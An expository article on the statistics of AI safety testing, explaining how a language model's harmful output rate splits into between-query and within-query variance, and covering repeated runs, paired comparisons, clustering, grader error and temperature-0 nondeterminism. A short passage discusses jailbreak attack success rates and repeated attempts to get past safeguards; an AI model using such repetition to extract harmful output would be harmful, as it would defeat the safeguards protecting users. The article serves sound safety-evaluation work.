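# Random variation and stable per-query risk in a language model's harmful output rate

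## What a harmful output rate measures

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers test these models for safety before release, commonly by measuring the harmful output rate, which is the share of outputs labeled harmful. The tester sends the model a set of queries, each made up of the exact text the model has to answer and its context. A grader, either a person or another model, then labels each output harmful or not. Each output is one run of its query, and a second run of the same query can turn out differently because the model picks its words partly at random.

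Suppose two models, A and B, both have a harmful output rate of 1%. In model A, every query produces a harmful output 1% of the time. In model B, one query in a hundred always produces one and the other ninety-nine never do. A tester who picks 1,000 queries at random and runs each once will see about ten harmful outputs from either model, give or take three. The count follows the same binomial distribution for both models (1,000 trials with a 1% chance on each), so no analysis of those labels can distinguish A from B, and running 100,000 queries once each wouldn't change that.

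Running the same 1,000 queries a second time distinguishes the two models. Model B fails on the same queries as before. Model A again fails on about ten, but almost certainly a different ten, since the chance that any query fails both times is a little under 10%. B's developer can therefore look for what the failing queries have in common, but A's failing queries are no riskier than the rest. A user who keeps resending one query to A will eventually get a harmful output, whereas resending a query to B doesn't change whether the output is harmful.

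Larsen (2025) points out in *The Instability of Safety* that safety benchmarks typically try each prompt only once, which amounts to assuming that a single run is representative.

### How a model produces a run

A model builds its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which holds tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula named the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For token i, with score zᵢ, the probability is

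exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-support assistant with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
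|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every column. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the least likely token's probability from roughly one in a thousand to about one in thirteen.

The software next draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects the first token, a number between 0.637 and 0.839 selects the second, and so on. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Because each token affects the calculations that follow, one unlikely draw near the start can completely change the rest of the output. As the temperature falls towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring token. The scores can't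 be divided by zero, so software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually selects the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

### Two draws

When the model and its settings are fixed, each complete output to a query has a definite probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The per-query risk, p, is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that the grader would label harmful. There are too many possible outputs to compute this sum directly. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A tester can instead estimate p by running the query many times and taking the share of outputs that the grader labels harmful.

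Testing and ordinary use therefore both involve two draws. The first is a query from the query distribution, the population that test queries or users' queries are assumed to come from. The second is a run of that query, which fails with probability p. The harmful output rate estimates the average of p over the query distribution. That average is 0.01 both when p is 0.01 for every query (model A) and when p is 1 for one query in a hundred and 0 for the rest (model B).

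Real models fall somewhere between A and B, and they can move along that range without any change in the average. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 100 harmful prompts. They ran each prompt 49 times under each of 49 combinations of temperature and related settings. The average rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the per-query risks changed a good deal. As the temperature rose, the risk fell for many prompts, while more of the prompts with practically no risk acquired a small one. A tester who ran each prompt only once would have seen a nearly constant rate and might well have concluded that temperature made no difference.

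The definition of p includes the grader as well as the model. Larsen's grader, itself a language model, labeled each output as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 5.9% of the outputs fully complied with a harmful request and another 10.9% partly did. The harmful output rate is therefore 5.9% or 16.8%, depending on whether the tester counts partial compliance.

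Graders also make mistakes, and these do not average out over more runs. Chouldechova and colleagues show the effect in the simple case where the grader's error rates are the same for every query. The average measured rate is the true rate times the share of harmful outputs the grader catches, plus the share of outputs that are harmless times the grader's false-alarm rate. If a model has a true rate of 1%, and the grader catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the test will show about 1.9% on average, and more than half of the flagged outputs will be false alarms. Low rates are especially prone to this error because almost every output is harmless and could be wrongly flagged.

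### Two meanings of "irreducible"

Both draws involve chance. Which part of this chance is irreducible, meaning that no amount of testing will remove it, depends on what the tester wants to know.

Even a tester who knows that p for a query is exactly 0.3 can't be sure whether the next run will produce a harmful output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point when it says that "deployment risks themselves are stochastic". In its setup, chance affects both which queries users send and which output each query gets, so next month's harm would be uncertain even if every p were known exactly.

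*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variance between questions irreducible, because the differences between queries remain however often a tester repeats them. The paper studies the error in test scores, mostly on tests of correct answers rather than of harm. A tester can remove the run-to-run part of that error by repeating each query enough times. When p is 0.3, a hundred runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 runs reduce it to about half a point.

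Suppose a tester picks 100 queries at random and runs each one 100 times on models A and B. For model A, the 10,000 runs give a rate of 1%, plus or minus about 0.1 percentage points. For model B, there is a 37% chance that the set contains none of the queries that fail, in which case none of the 10,000 runs produces harmful output. There is also a 37% chance that it contains exactly one, which gives a rate of 1%, and an 18% chance that it contains two, which gives a rate of 2%. Running each of the same 100 queries a million times would not change these odds.

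The variance between queries is "irreducible" only in the sense that it is a fixed property of the model and the query distribution. The error it causes in an average still shrinks as the number of queries grows. Wang allows an exception for tests where only the listed questions matter, such as a driving-theory exam with published questions. A tester who cares only about 100 particular queries can likewise ignore the variance between queries.

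### Random for whom?

The random numbers behind a run come from a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that if the seed, model, text, settings and numerical computation are all the same, the run is the same too. With all of these fixed, every query would either always fail or never fail, so p could only be 0 or 1.

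Hardly anyone can fully control the randomness of a model on someone else's servers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that even greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers, can give different outputs because of limited numerical precision. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, and now and then a different token. The system is therefore deterministic for the operator, who could in principle replay the same requests in the same batches, but random for a single user, who cannot see the other requests.

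Per-query risk therefore depends on what the tester and the user hold fixed. Fixing the seed makes a test repeatable, but the test then covers only one of the many runs that users will get. Wang calls the practice brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. Lowering the temperature also reduces the variation, but it can shift the average too, so a test at temperature 0 may measure a different p from the one users face at temperature 1.

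### Why scale matters

Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note, while deployed models process billions a day. OpenAI was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*. At that volume, an average risk of one in a million means about 2,500 harmful outputs every day. A test of 1,000 queries with one run each would produce no harmful output about 999 times out of 1,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) observed such small risks in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, where some queries produced a harmful output only after 10,000 runs or more.

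### The same quantities under other names

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary, and the same quantity turns up under several names.

| Term | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Run | output (Jones and colleagues); response (Larsen); prediction (Wang) |
| Per-query risk | elicitation probability (Jones and colleagues); query-risk (Angell and colleagues); per-prompt one-shot success probability (Chouldechova and colleagues) |
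| Query distribution | goal distribution (Chouldechova and colleagues) |
| Grader | judge (Angell and colleagues; Chouldechova and colleagues; Larsen) |
| Between-query variance | data variance (Wang) |
| Within-query variance | prediction variance (Wang) |

Larsen's "per-prompt compliance rate" is the share of 20 runs on a prompt in which the model fully complies. This is close to per-query risk, but the runs span four temperatures, so the rate estimates an average of four different risks.

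"Attack success rate" is a more ambiguous term. Sometimes it means the harmful output rate with one run per query. Often, though, a query counts as a success for the attacker if any of up to K attempts succeeds, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains. If the attempts are independent and have the same p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 0.01, this rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90, so with 90 attempts model A scores about 60% while model B still scores 1%.

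Published comparisons have mixed success rates from a single attempt with success rates from many attempts. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new method for getting past a model's safeguards scored 89% and an older one scored 31%, but the new method had 392 attempts at each prompt and the older one had a single attempt. A prompt that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

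## Separating variation between queries from variation between runs

Models A and B have the same harmful output rate but need different repairs, so a tester needs to measure where a real model falls between them. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, provides a way to do this. Miller (2024) introduced this method to language model testing in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. That paper covers scores on tests of knowledge and skill, but the algebra is the same for harmful outputs.

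### Dividing the variance

Each run scores 1 if the grader labels it harmful and 0 if not. For a single run of a randomly chosen query, the score is 1 with probability μ, the average per-query risk, and its variance is μ(1−μ). This total variance depends only on the average, so it is the same for A and B.

For one particular query with risk p, the score has variance p(1−p). The average of this over the query distribution, written E[p(1−p)], is the within-query variance. The between-query variance is the variance of p itself, Var(p), which equals E[p²] − μ². Since E[p(1−p)] equals μ − E[p²], the term E[p²] cancels when the two are added:

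Var(p) + E[p(1−p)] = μ − μ² = μ(1−μ)

The between-query share is the part of the total that comes from differences between queries:

between-query share = Var(p) / [μ(1−μ)]

The share is 0 for model A, where Var(p) is zero, and 1 for model B, where p(1−p) is zero for every query.

The share also helps predict whether a failure will repeat. If a randomly chosen query fails on one run, the chance that it fails on a second is E[p²]/μ, which equals μ + (1−μ) × share. With a rate of 1% and a share of one half, that chance is about 50%. Statisticians call the share the intraclass correlation because it is the correlation between two runs of the same query.

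Real tests with the same average score can differ in how much of their variation is between questions and how much is between runs. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their accuracy varied more from question to question on the table task than on the logic task, but their results on each table question were more consistent between runs.

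*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio called "error-incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a consistent mistake. If the right result is always a harmless output, the squared-error version of this ratio is E[p(1−p)]/μ, which is very close to one minus the between-query share when harm is rare. The two quantities differ at high harm rates. If a model fails 90% of the time on every query, its between-query share is 0, so all of its variance is within queries, but its error-incoherence is only 10% because it is consistently wrong.

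### What one run per query cannot reveal

One run per query can't distinguish model A from model B, and the same holds for any two distributions of p with the same mean. Suppose a tester picks n queries independently and runs each once. Each query fails with probability E[p] = μ, whatever the distribution of p looks like, and the queries are independent. The probability of any particular list of labels with k failures is therefore

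μᵏ(1−μ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The distribution of p enters this expression only through its mean, so the labels contain no information about the share, however large n is.

The proof covers only what can be inferred from the labels, but a tester also has the text of the queries. Suppose ten of 1,000 queries fail, and all ten are among the fifty on one topic. If the true failure rates are 20% on that topic and zero elsewhere, the difference between topics accounts for 19% of the total variance. The between-query share could then be anywhere from 19% to 100%, because the labels don't show whether the ten failing queries are riskier than the other forty on that topic.

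Two runs per query are enough to determine the share of variation that lies between queries. The probability that both runs of a query fail is E[p²], which together with μ gives Var(p). In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) prove a more general result: t runs per query determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, and nothing more. Two runs therefore determine the share but not the shape of the distribution. For example, one model might fail half the time on 2% of queries and never on the rest, while another always fails on about 0.5% of queries and fails about 0.5% of the time on the rest. Both have a rate of 1% and a share of about 49%, and two runs per query give practically the same data for both. With three runs, about 0.25% of queries fail every time in the first model and about 0.5% in the second.

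Tian and colleagues also show that with t runs per query, no method can guarantee an average error in the recovered distribution below 1/(4t), even with unlimited queries. For ten runs that is 0.025, which is larger than most of the per-query risks in a typical safety test. This bound is for the least favourable distribution, and easier cases need less data. They also tested whether some litters of puppies have a higher chance of males than others, using litters of at least ten from a Norwegian Kennel Club dataset. The estimated distribution was indistinguishable from every litter having a chance of one half, which resembles model A.

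### Estimating the split

Suppose a tester runs each query m times, and let p̂ be the share of a query's runs that fail. The average of p̂(1−p̂) is a natural estimate of the within-query variance, but it is too low by a factor of (m−1)/m, because p̂ is fitted to the same few runs. Multiplying by the inverse corrects it:

within-query variance = mean of p̂(1−p̂) × m/(m−1)

The variance of p̂ across queries is, in turn, too high as an estimate of Var(p). Luck spreads the observed rates out even when every query has the same risk, and it adds 1/m of the within-query variance on average. So:

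between-query variance = Var(p̂) − (within-query variance)/m

This subtraction matters a great deal when each query has few runs. If a tester runs each of model A's queries twice and skips the subtraction, the estimated share is near 50% when the true share is 0. Wang tested the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, with five runs per question. Without it, the estimated between-question variance of the difference between two models was off by about 70%, even after resampling enlarged the sample to 2,000 questions. Adding queries doesn't help because the bias is the same for every query. The corrected estimate can fall slightly below zero when the queries are alike, and testers usually report that as zero.

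As an example, take 1,000 queries with ten runs each.

| Number of queries | Failures in 10 runs | p̂ | p̂(1−p̂) | p̂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

There are 130 failures in 10,000 runs, a rate of 1.3%. The mean of p̂(1−p̂) is 30 × 0.09 / 1,000 = 0.0027, and multiplying by 10/9 gives a within-query variance of 0.003. The mean of p̂² is 0.0103, so Var(p̂) is 0.0103 − 0.013², or about 0.0101. Subtracting 0.0003, which is the within-query variance divided by the 10 runs per query, leaves a between-query variance of about 0.0098. The total variance is 0.0128, and about 77% of it is between queries.

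This model is much closer to B than to A. Ten queries account for 100 of the 130 failures (77%), and repairing only those ten would reduce the rate on this set to 0.3%. The 77% is uncertain because it is based on only ten queries. A 95% interval for the proportion of such queries in the wider population is about 0.5% to 1.8%, which would put their share of failures between about 62% and 85%.

The thirty single failures are harder to interpret, because one failure in ten runs is compatible with any risk from about 0.3% to 45% when each query is considered separately. Looking at all the queries together narrows that range a lot. If the failures came from queries with a 10% risk, it would take about 77 such queries to produce thirty single failures, and about fifteen others would have failed exactly twice, but none did. The results fit better with a risk of about 0.3% on each of the 990 queries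 that don't always fail. They are also just compatible with a risk of 2.7% on about 110 of those queries and no risk on the rest.

So the tester doesn't know whether those thirty queries are riskier than the rest or failed by chance. The answer hardly affects the split, because the within-query variance is close to 0.003 either way, but it does affect which repair is needed. Running the thirty queries ten more times each would help, because the 300 new runs should produce about one failure if the risk is spread evenly and about eight if it is concentrated. For the same reason, p̂ = 0.1 is a poor estimate of the risk for any of these queries. The results for the other 970 suggest a much lower figure, and Tian and colleagues describe how to use the recovered distribution to adjust such estimates.

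When harm is rare, a tester can estimate the share with far fewer runs by running every query once and rerunning only the failures. In the example, a single pass would produce about thirteen failures, and about ten of those queries would fail again. The chance of a second failure is μ + (1−μ) × share, so ten out of thirteen again implies a share of about 77%. This takes thirteen extra runs instead of the 9,000 that the full design needs. With so few failures, the estimate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. The tester must also leave the original failing runs out of the count, because those queries were chosen for having failed.

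### More queries or more runs

With n queries and m runs of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

[Var(p) + E[p(1−p)]/m] / n

Adding queries shrinks both terms, while adding runs per query shrinks only the second. In the example, running each of the 1,000 queries once would give a standard error of 0.36 percentage points. Running each query ten times would reduce it to 0.32, and unlimited runs would only reduce it to 0.31. Using the same 10,000 runs on 10,000 different queries would reduce it to 0.11.

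A tester who treats the 10,000 runs on 1,000 queries as independent will also report a standard error of 0.11, which is too small. The correct variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m−1) × share, here 7.9, so the correct standard error is 2.8 times as large. The difference could be even bigger in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), which used 90 safety prompts with 100 runs each at temperature 0. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models tested, produced harmful output in 1.26% of its 9,000 runs. The standard error would be about 0.12 percentage points if all the prompts had the same risk, but about 1.2 points if each prompt always failed or never failed, the same as running each prompt once. The 100 runs per prompt were meant to find intermittent failures that a single run would miss, and they are well suited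 to that.

These figures are for the wider population of queries. For the 1,000 queries in the set alone, Var(p) drops out and the standard error in the example is 0.05 percentage points. NIST calls accuracy on the wider population generalized accuracy and accuracy on the fixed set benchmark accuracy. It notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the population the questions came from.

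Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much an interval's correct width depends on whether it applies to new problems or only to the ones tested. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the LeetCode website, five times each, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. Treating all the runs as independent produced intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide for the same 99 problems. For the median model, 74% of the variation was between problems, so even unlimited repetition could narrow its interval by only 14%.

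If new queries cost nothing, one run each is the best way to estimate the mean. Usually they do cost something, because a person has to write them or check that they are realistic. Let c be the cost of a new query and s the cost of a run, including grading. A budget C then pays for n = C/(c + ms) queries, and the variance of the rate becomes

[Var(p) + E[p(1−p)]/m] × (c + ms) / C

Multiplying out gives two terms that depend on m. One is Var(p) × ms, which grows with m, and the other is E[p(1−p)] × c/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal:

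m* = √[(within-query variance / between-query variance) × (c/s)]

With the variances from the example and a query that costs as much as 20 runs, m* is √(0.305 × 20), or about 2.5. The test of 1,000 queries with ten runs each would cost as much as 30,000 runs. The same budget could also buy the following:

| Runs per query | Queries | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,428 | 0.30 |
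| 2 | 1,363 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1,304 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 428 | 0.48 |

The formula is much older than language models. Medical researchers use it to decide how many patients to recruit from each clinic or other group in a trial. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* applies it to repeated measurements of each person. With a cost of 60 for each person and 10 for each measurement, the formula gives 3.74 measurements per person. Calculated directly, the total cost falls from 12,180 with one measurement per person to 8,400 with four, then rises.

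The number of runs per problem doesn't need to be exactly optimal. In Zhou and colleagues' setting, five runs per problem is the best choice when adding a problem takes roughly 70 to 90 times the resources of a run. If a problem actually took ten times as much as that, staying with five runs would widen the interval by only 1.3%, and if it took a tenth as much, by 9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on a test like theirs is to estimate how much of the variation is between problems and how much is between runs, since repetition improves the precision of the mean so little. Two or three runs on half of their problems were enough to predict the between-problem share on the other half to within about 0.1 on average.

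The number of runs can also vary between queries. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats of selected ones, and uses the disagreement between repeats to bound the error. When the repeats mostly agree, its intervals are narrower for the same budget and confidence level.

### Comparing two models

Testers often want to know whether a new version of a model is safer than the old one. If they run both versions on the same queries, part of the variation between queries cancels out, because a query that is risky for one version tends to be risky for the other. Miller recommends taking the difference in score on each query and computing the standard error of those differences. Compared with treating the two results as separate tests, this paired comparison reduces the variance of the difference by 2 Cov(p₁, p₂)/n, where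 p₁ and p₂ are a query's risks under the two versions.

Suppose a safety update repairs five of the ten queries that always failed in the example and changes nothing else. On the same 1,000 queries, again with ten runs each, the rate falls from 1.3% to 0.8%. If the tester ignores the pairing, the standard error of the difference is 0.39 percentage points, and the 0.5-point fall looks like noise. With pairing, the standard error is 0.24 points, so the fall is slightly more than two standard errors and just passes the usual 5% threshold. This result should be treated with caution because the evidence consists of five queries that changed in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would agree one time in sixteen.

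Miller also gives a formula for the number of queries a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% level, with m runs per query on each model, it is

n = 7.85 × [Var(p₁ − p₂) + (W₁ + W₂)/m] / δ²

where W₁ and W₂ are the two within-query variances. To detect the half-point fall above, a tester would need about 1,750 queries with ten runs each, or about 3,450 queries with one run each. The second plan needs twice as many queries but only a fifth as many runs.

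Miller supplied the formulas but little data on how large the two kinds of variance are. Wang measured them for more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. For each pair, Wang split the variance of the difference in score into a part from the questions and a part from the runs. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the runs usually contributed more variance than the questions. On MATH500, with about 1,000 runs of each problem, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half the standard error due to the runs.

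This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that differences between problems account for most of the variation. But they studied one model at a time and used a lower temperature. In a paired comparison, models of similar ability tend to do worse on the same questions, so most of the variation between questions cancels. The variation between runs remains because the two models' runs are independent, so their variances add.

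Wang's figures for models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show how much a tester can gain. "Averaged" means each problem's score is an average over many runs.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one run | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2% | 2–4% |

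Pairing and averaging help about equally on their own. Together they help much more, since each removes the noise that the other leaves behind.

The balance between the two kinds of noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can work out what short programs do, Wang found that most of the variation was between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total was about the same. Miller gives a simple example of how this can happen, a true-or-false test in which the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. One third of the variance is then between questions and two thirds is within them. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1 and all of the variance is between questions. The total variance is one quarter in both cases. Lowering the temperature in this example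 turns variance that repeated runs could remove into variance that they can't, and Miller advises against doing it just to reduce noise.

All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and Wang says it is still unknown how far the findings extend to other tests. They may not extend to rare harms, because pairing works when the models fail on the same queries, as they tend to on hard mathematics problems, and two models with different safety training might fail on different ones. In the extreme case, two models like B would each always fail on 1% of queries, with no overlap between the two sets. Neither pairing nor any number of repeated runs would then reduce the noise. A tester comparing two models on rare harms should therefore measure how much of the variation is between queries and how much is between runs for that pair, rather than assume that variation between runs is larger.

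### Queries that resemble each other

The formulas so far assume that the tester picked each query independently. But many evaluation sets contain groups of related queries, such as rewordings or translations of one request. If the model fails on one query in a group, it is more likely to fail on the others, so each adds less information than an unrelated query would.

The usual remedy is the clustered standard error, which treats each group as the unit that the tester picked at random. The tester subtracts the overall average from each query's score, adds up these deviations within each group, squares each group's total, and adds the squares. The clustered standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by the number of queries. When scores within groups are unrelated, it is about the same as the ordinary standard error. When the queries in a group always succeed or fail together,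 the effective sample size is the number of groups.

Miller computed both ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.1 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. Wang's measurements do not include this correction for clustering.

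Clustering can affect a safety test just as badly. Suppose the 1,000 queries in the example are 100 requests in ten wordings each, and the ten queries that always fail are all wordings of one request. The clustered standard error is then about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.32 from the ordinary formula. The harmful output rate is still 1.3%, but most of it comes from one request out of 100, and another set of 100 requests might well contain no such request, or two.

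### Variation from the grader

Some apparent variation between queries or runs can come from the grader. It adds to the within-query variance if it labels the same output differently on different occasions, and to the between-query variance if it consistently misjudges outputs for certain queries.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the size of these effects on 141 model responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three language models graded each response repeatedly, with different wordings of the grading instructions. The responses stayed fixed, so the analysis covers variation between graders and between responses but not between runs of the tested models. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular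 responses accounted for another 17%. Random variation when the same grader repeated a judgment accounted for less than 0.5%.

Messing then projected how precise other designs would be. Using three graders and three sets of instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Increasing to five sets of instructions and repeating every judgment eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

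## What makes the same request fail on one run and not on another

A query's label can change from one run to the next because the model picks tokens at random, the computation behind each token involves small rounding errors, and the grader may judge the same output differently each time. Outside a test, people also rarely word a request in exactly the same way, and each new wording is a new query with its own risk.

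### The random choice of tokens

In a study released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, Larsen measured how often repeated runs of a query get different labels. Larsen tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model answered 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 outputs. The requests were direct, with no added text designed to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku then labeled each output as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

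A query "flips" if its runs don't all have the same label. The table gives the percentage of queries that flipped in five runs.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 12.7 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 19.4 |

Between 72% and 82% of queries, depending on the model, kept the same label over all 20 runs. On average, 24.9% of queries flipped, some of them only between refusal and partial compliance. That average falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as a refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance.

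The unstable requests were concentrated among those involving copyright. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs shared a label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking, 20% of those about misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm. About 46% of the outputs to copyright requests fully complied. Larsen attributes the instability to safety training, which gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it ambiguous whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. The same models would probably have looked safer and more stable on an evaluation set with fewer copyright requests.

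Flip rates are easy to misread because they depend on the number of runs. With two labels and m independent runs, a query with risk p flips with probability

1 − pᵐ − (1−p)ᵐ

In model A, where every query has a risk of 1%, about 5% of queries flip in five runs, 18% in 20 runs and 63% in 100 runs. Only the number of runs changes, and the between-query share is 0 throughout. So Larsen's 19.4% from five runs at temperature 1 can't be compared directly with the 24.9% from 20 runs, and the mixture of temperatures in the larger figure is a second obstacle to comparing them.

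Even when the number of runs is fixed, the flip rate does not determine the between-query share. Suppose another model fails half the time on 5.2% of queries and never on the rest. Its flip rate in five runs is about 5%, the same as model A's, but its between-query share is about 49%. With exactly two runs, the formula reduces to 2p(1−p), so the flip rate is twice the within-query variance. A tester with more runs can estimate this two-run flip rate by comparing every pair of runs of the same query and counting how often they disagree.

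Larsen also compared single runs with the majority label, the one that most runs of a query receive. For Llama 3.1 8B, graded by Llama 3.1 70B, a single run agreed with the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the single run is one of the five that decide the majority. Even if a query fails half the time, a run will agree with the majority of its own group of five about 69% of the time.

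The majority label also hides rare harm, which is a more serious problem for anyone trying to measure it. If a query has a 10% risk, the chance that at least three of five runs are harmful is 0.9%. A model with that risk on every query would produce harmful output in one run out of ten, yet the majority label would be harmless for more than 99% of queries. Adding runs makes a harmful majority label even less likely.

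Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt because three runs reproduce the majority label about 95% of the time. That standard is reasonable for deciding how a model usually responds, but if a query has a 1% risk of a harmful output on each run, three runs have only a 3% chance of producing one. A tester looking for rare failures therefore needs more runs and should record the number of harmful outputs instead of a majority label.

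Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model in the study, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. Larsen estimates that a user would need two attempts on average to get a harmful output from the median combination in this group. The typical failing combination therefore looks very risky, partly because 20 runs tend to miss the less risky ones. A combination with a 1% risk per run has an 82% chance of producing no harmful output in 20 runs.

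### Rounding at temperature 0

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) doesn't choose tokens at random, yet 5% to 12% of Larsen's queries still flipped under it. To see why, Larsen compared the text of the outputs. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Most of the differences didn't affect the label, which varied on only 9% of prompts for Qwen.

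Thinking Machines looked at this more closely by running a harmless prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The runs produced 80 different outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The two continuations presumably had almost equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to change which scored higher.

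Thinking Machines argue that this variation arises because the batch size changes from run to run, which can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. They reject, for the calculations a language model uses to produce text, the common explanation that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. When they repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a chip, the results were identical to the last digit. When they rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs to the Feynman prompt matched.

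The fix slows the model down. In Thinking Machines' speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a program for running language models. This version has an average slowdown of about 34% and lets the user set a seed for each request, which makes runs repeatable even above temperature 0.

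In a safety test, the near-tie could be between the first word of a refusal and the first word of a harmful answer. The per-query risk at temperature 0 could then be between 0 and 1 and depend on how busy the server is. A tester who runs the query on an idle machine might get the same refusal every time, while some users of a busy service get the harmful answer. Repeating the test under a realistic load would reveal this.

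### Disagreement between graders

Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larsen looked at the prompts for which all five outputs were identical, so any difference in the labels had to come from the grader. The labels differed for only one of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for nine of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader therefore caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0. The true number is probably higher, since this method can't detect grader errors when the outputs differ. Larsen ran the grader at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise.

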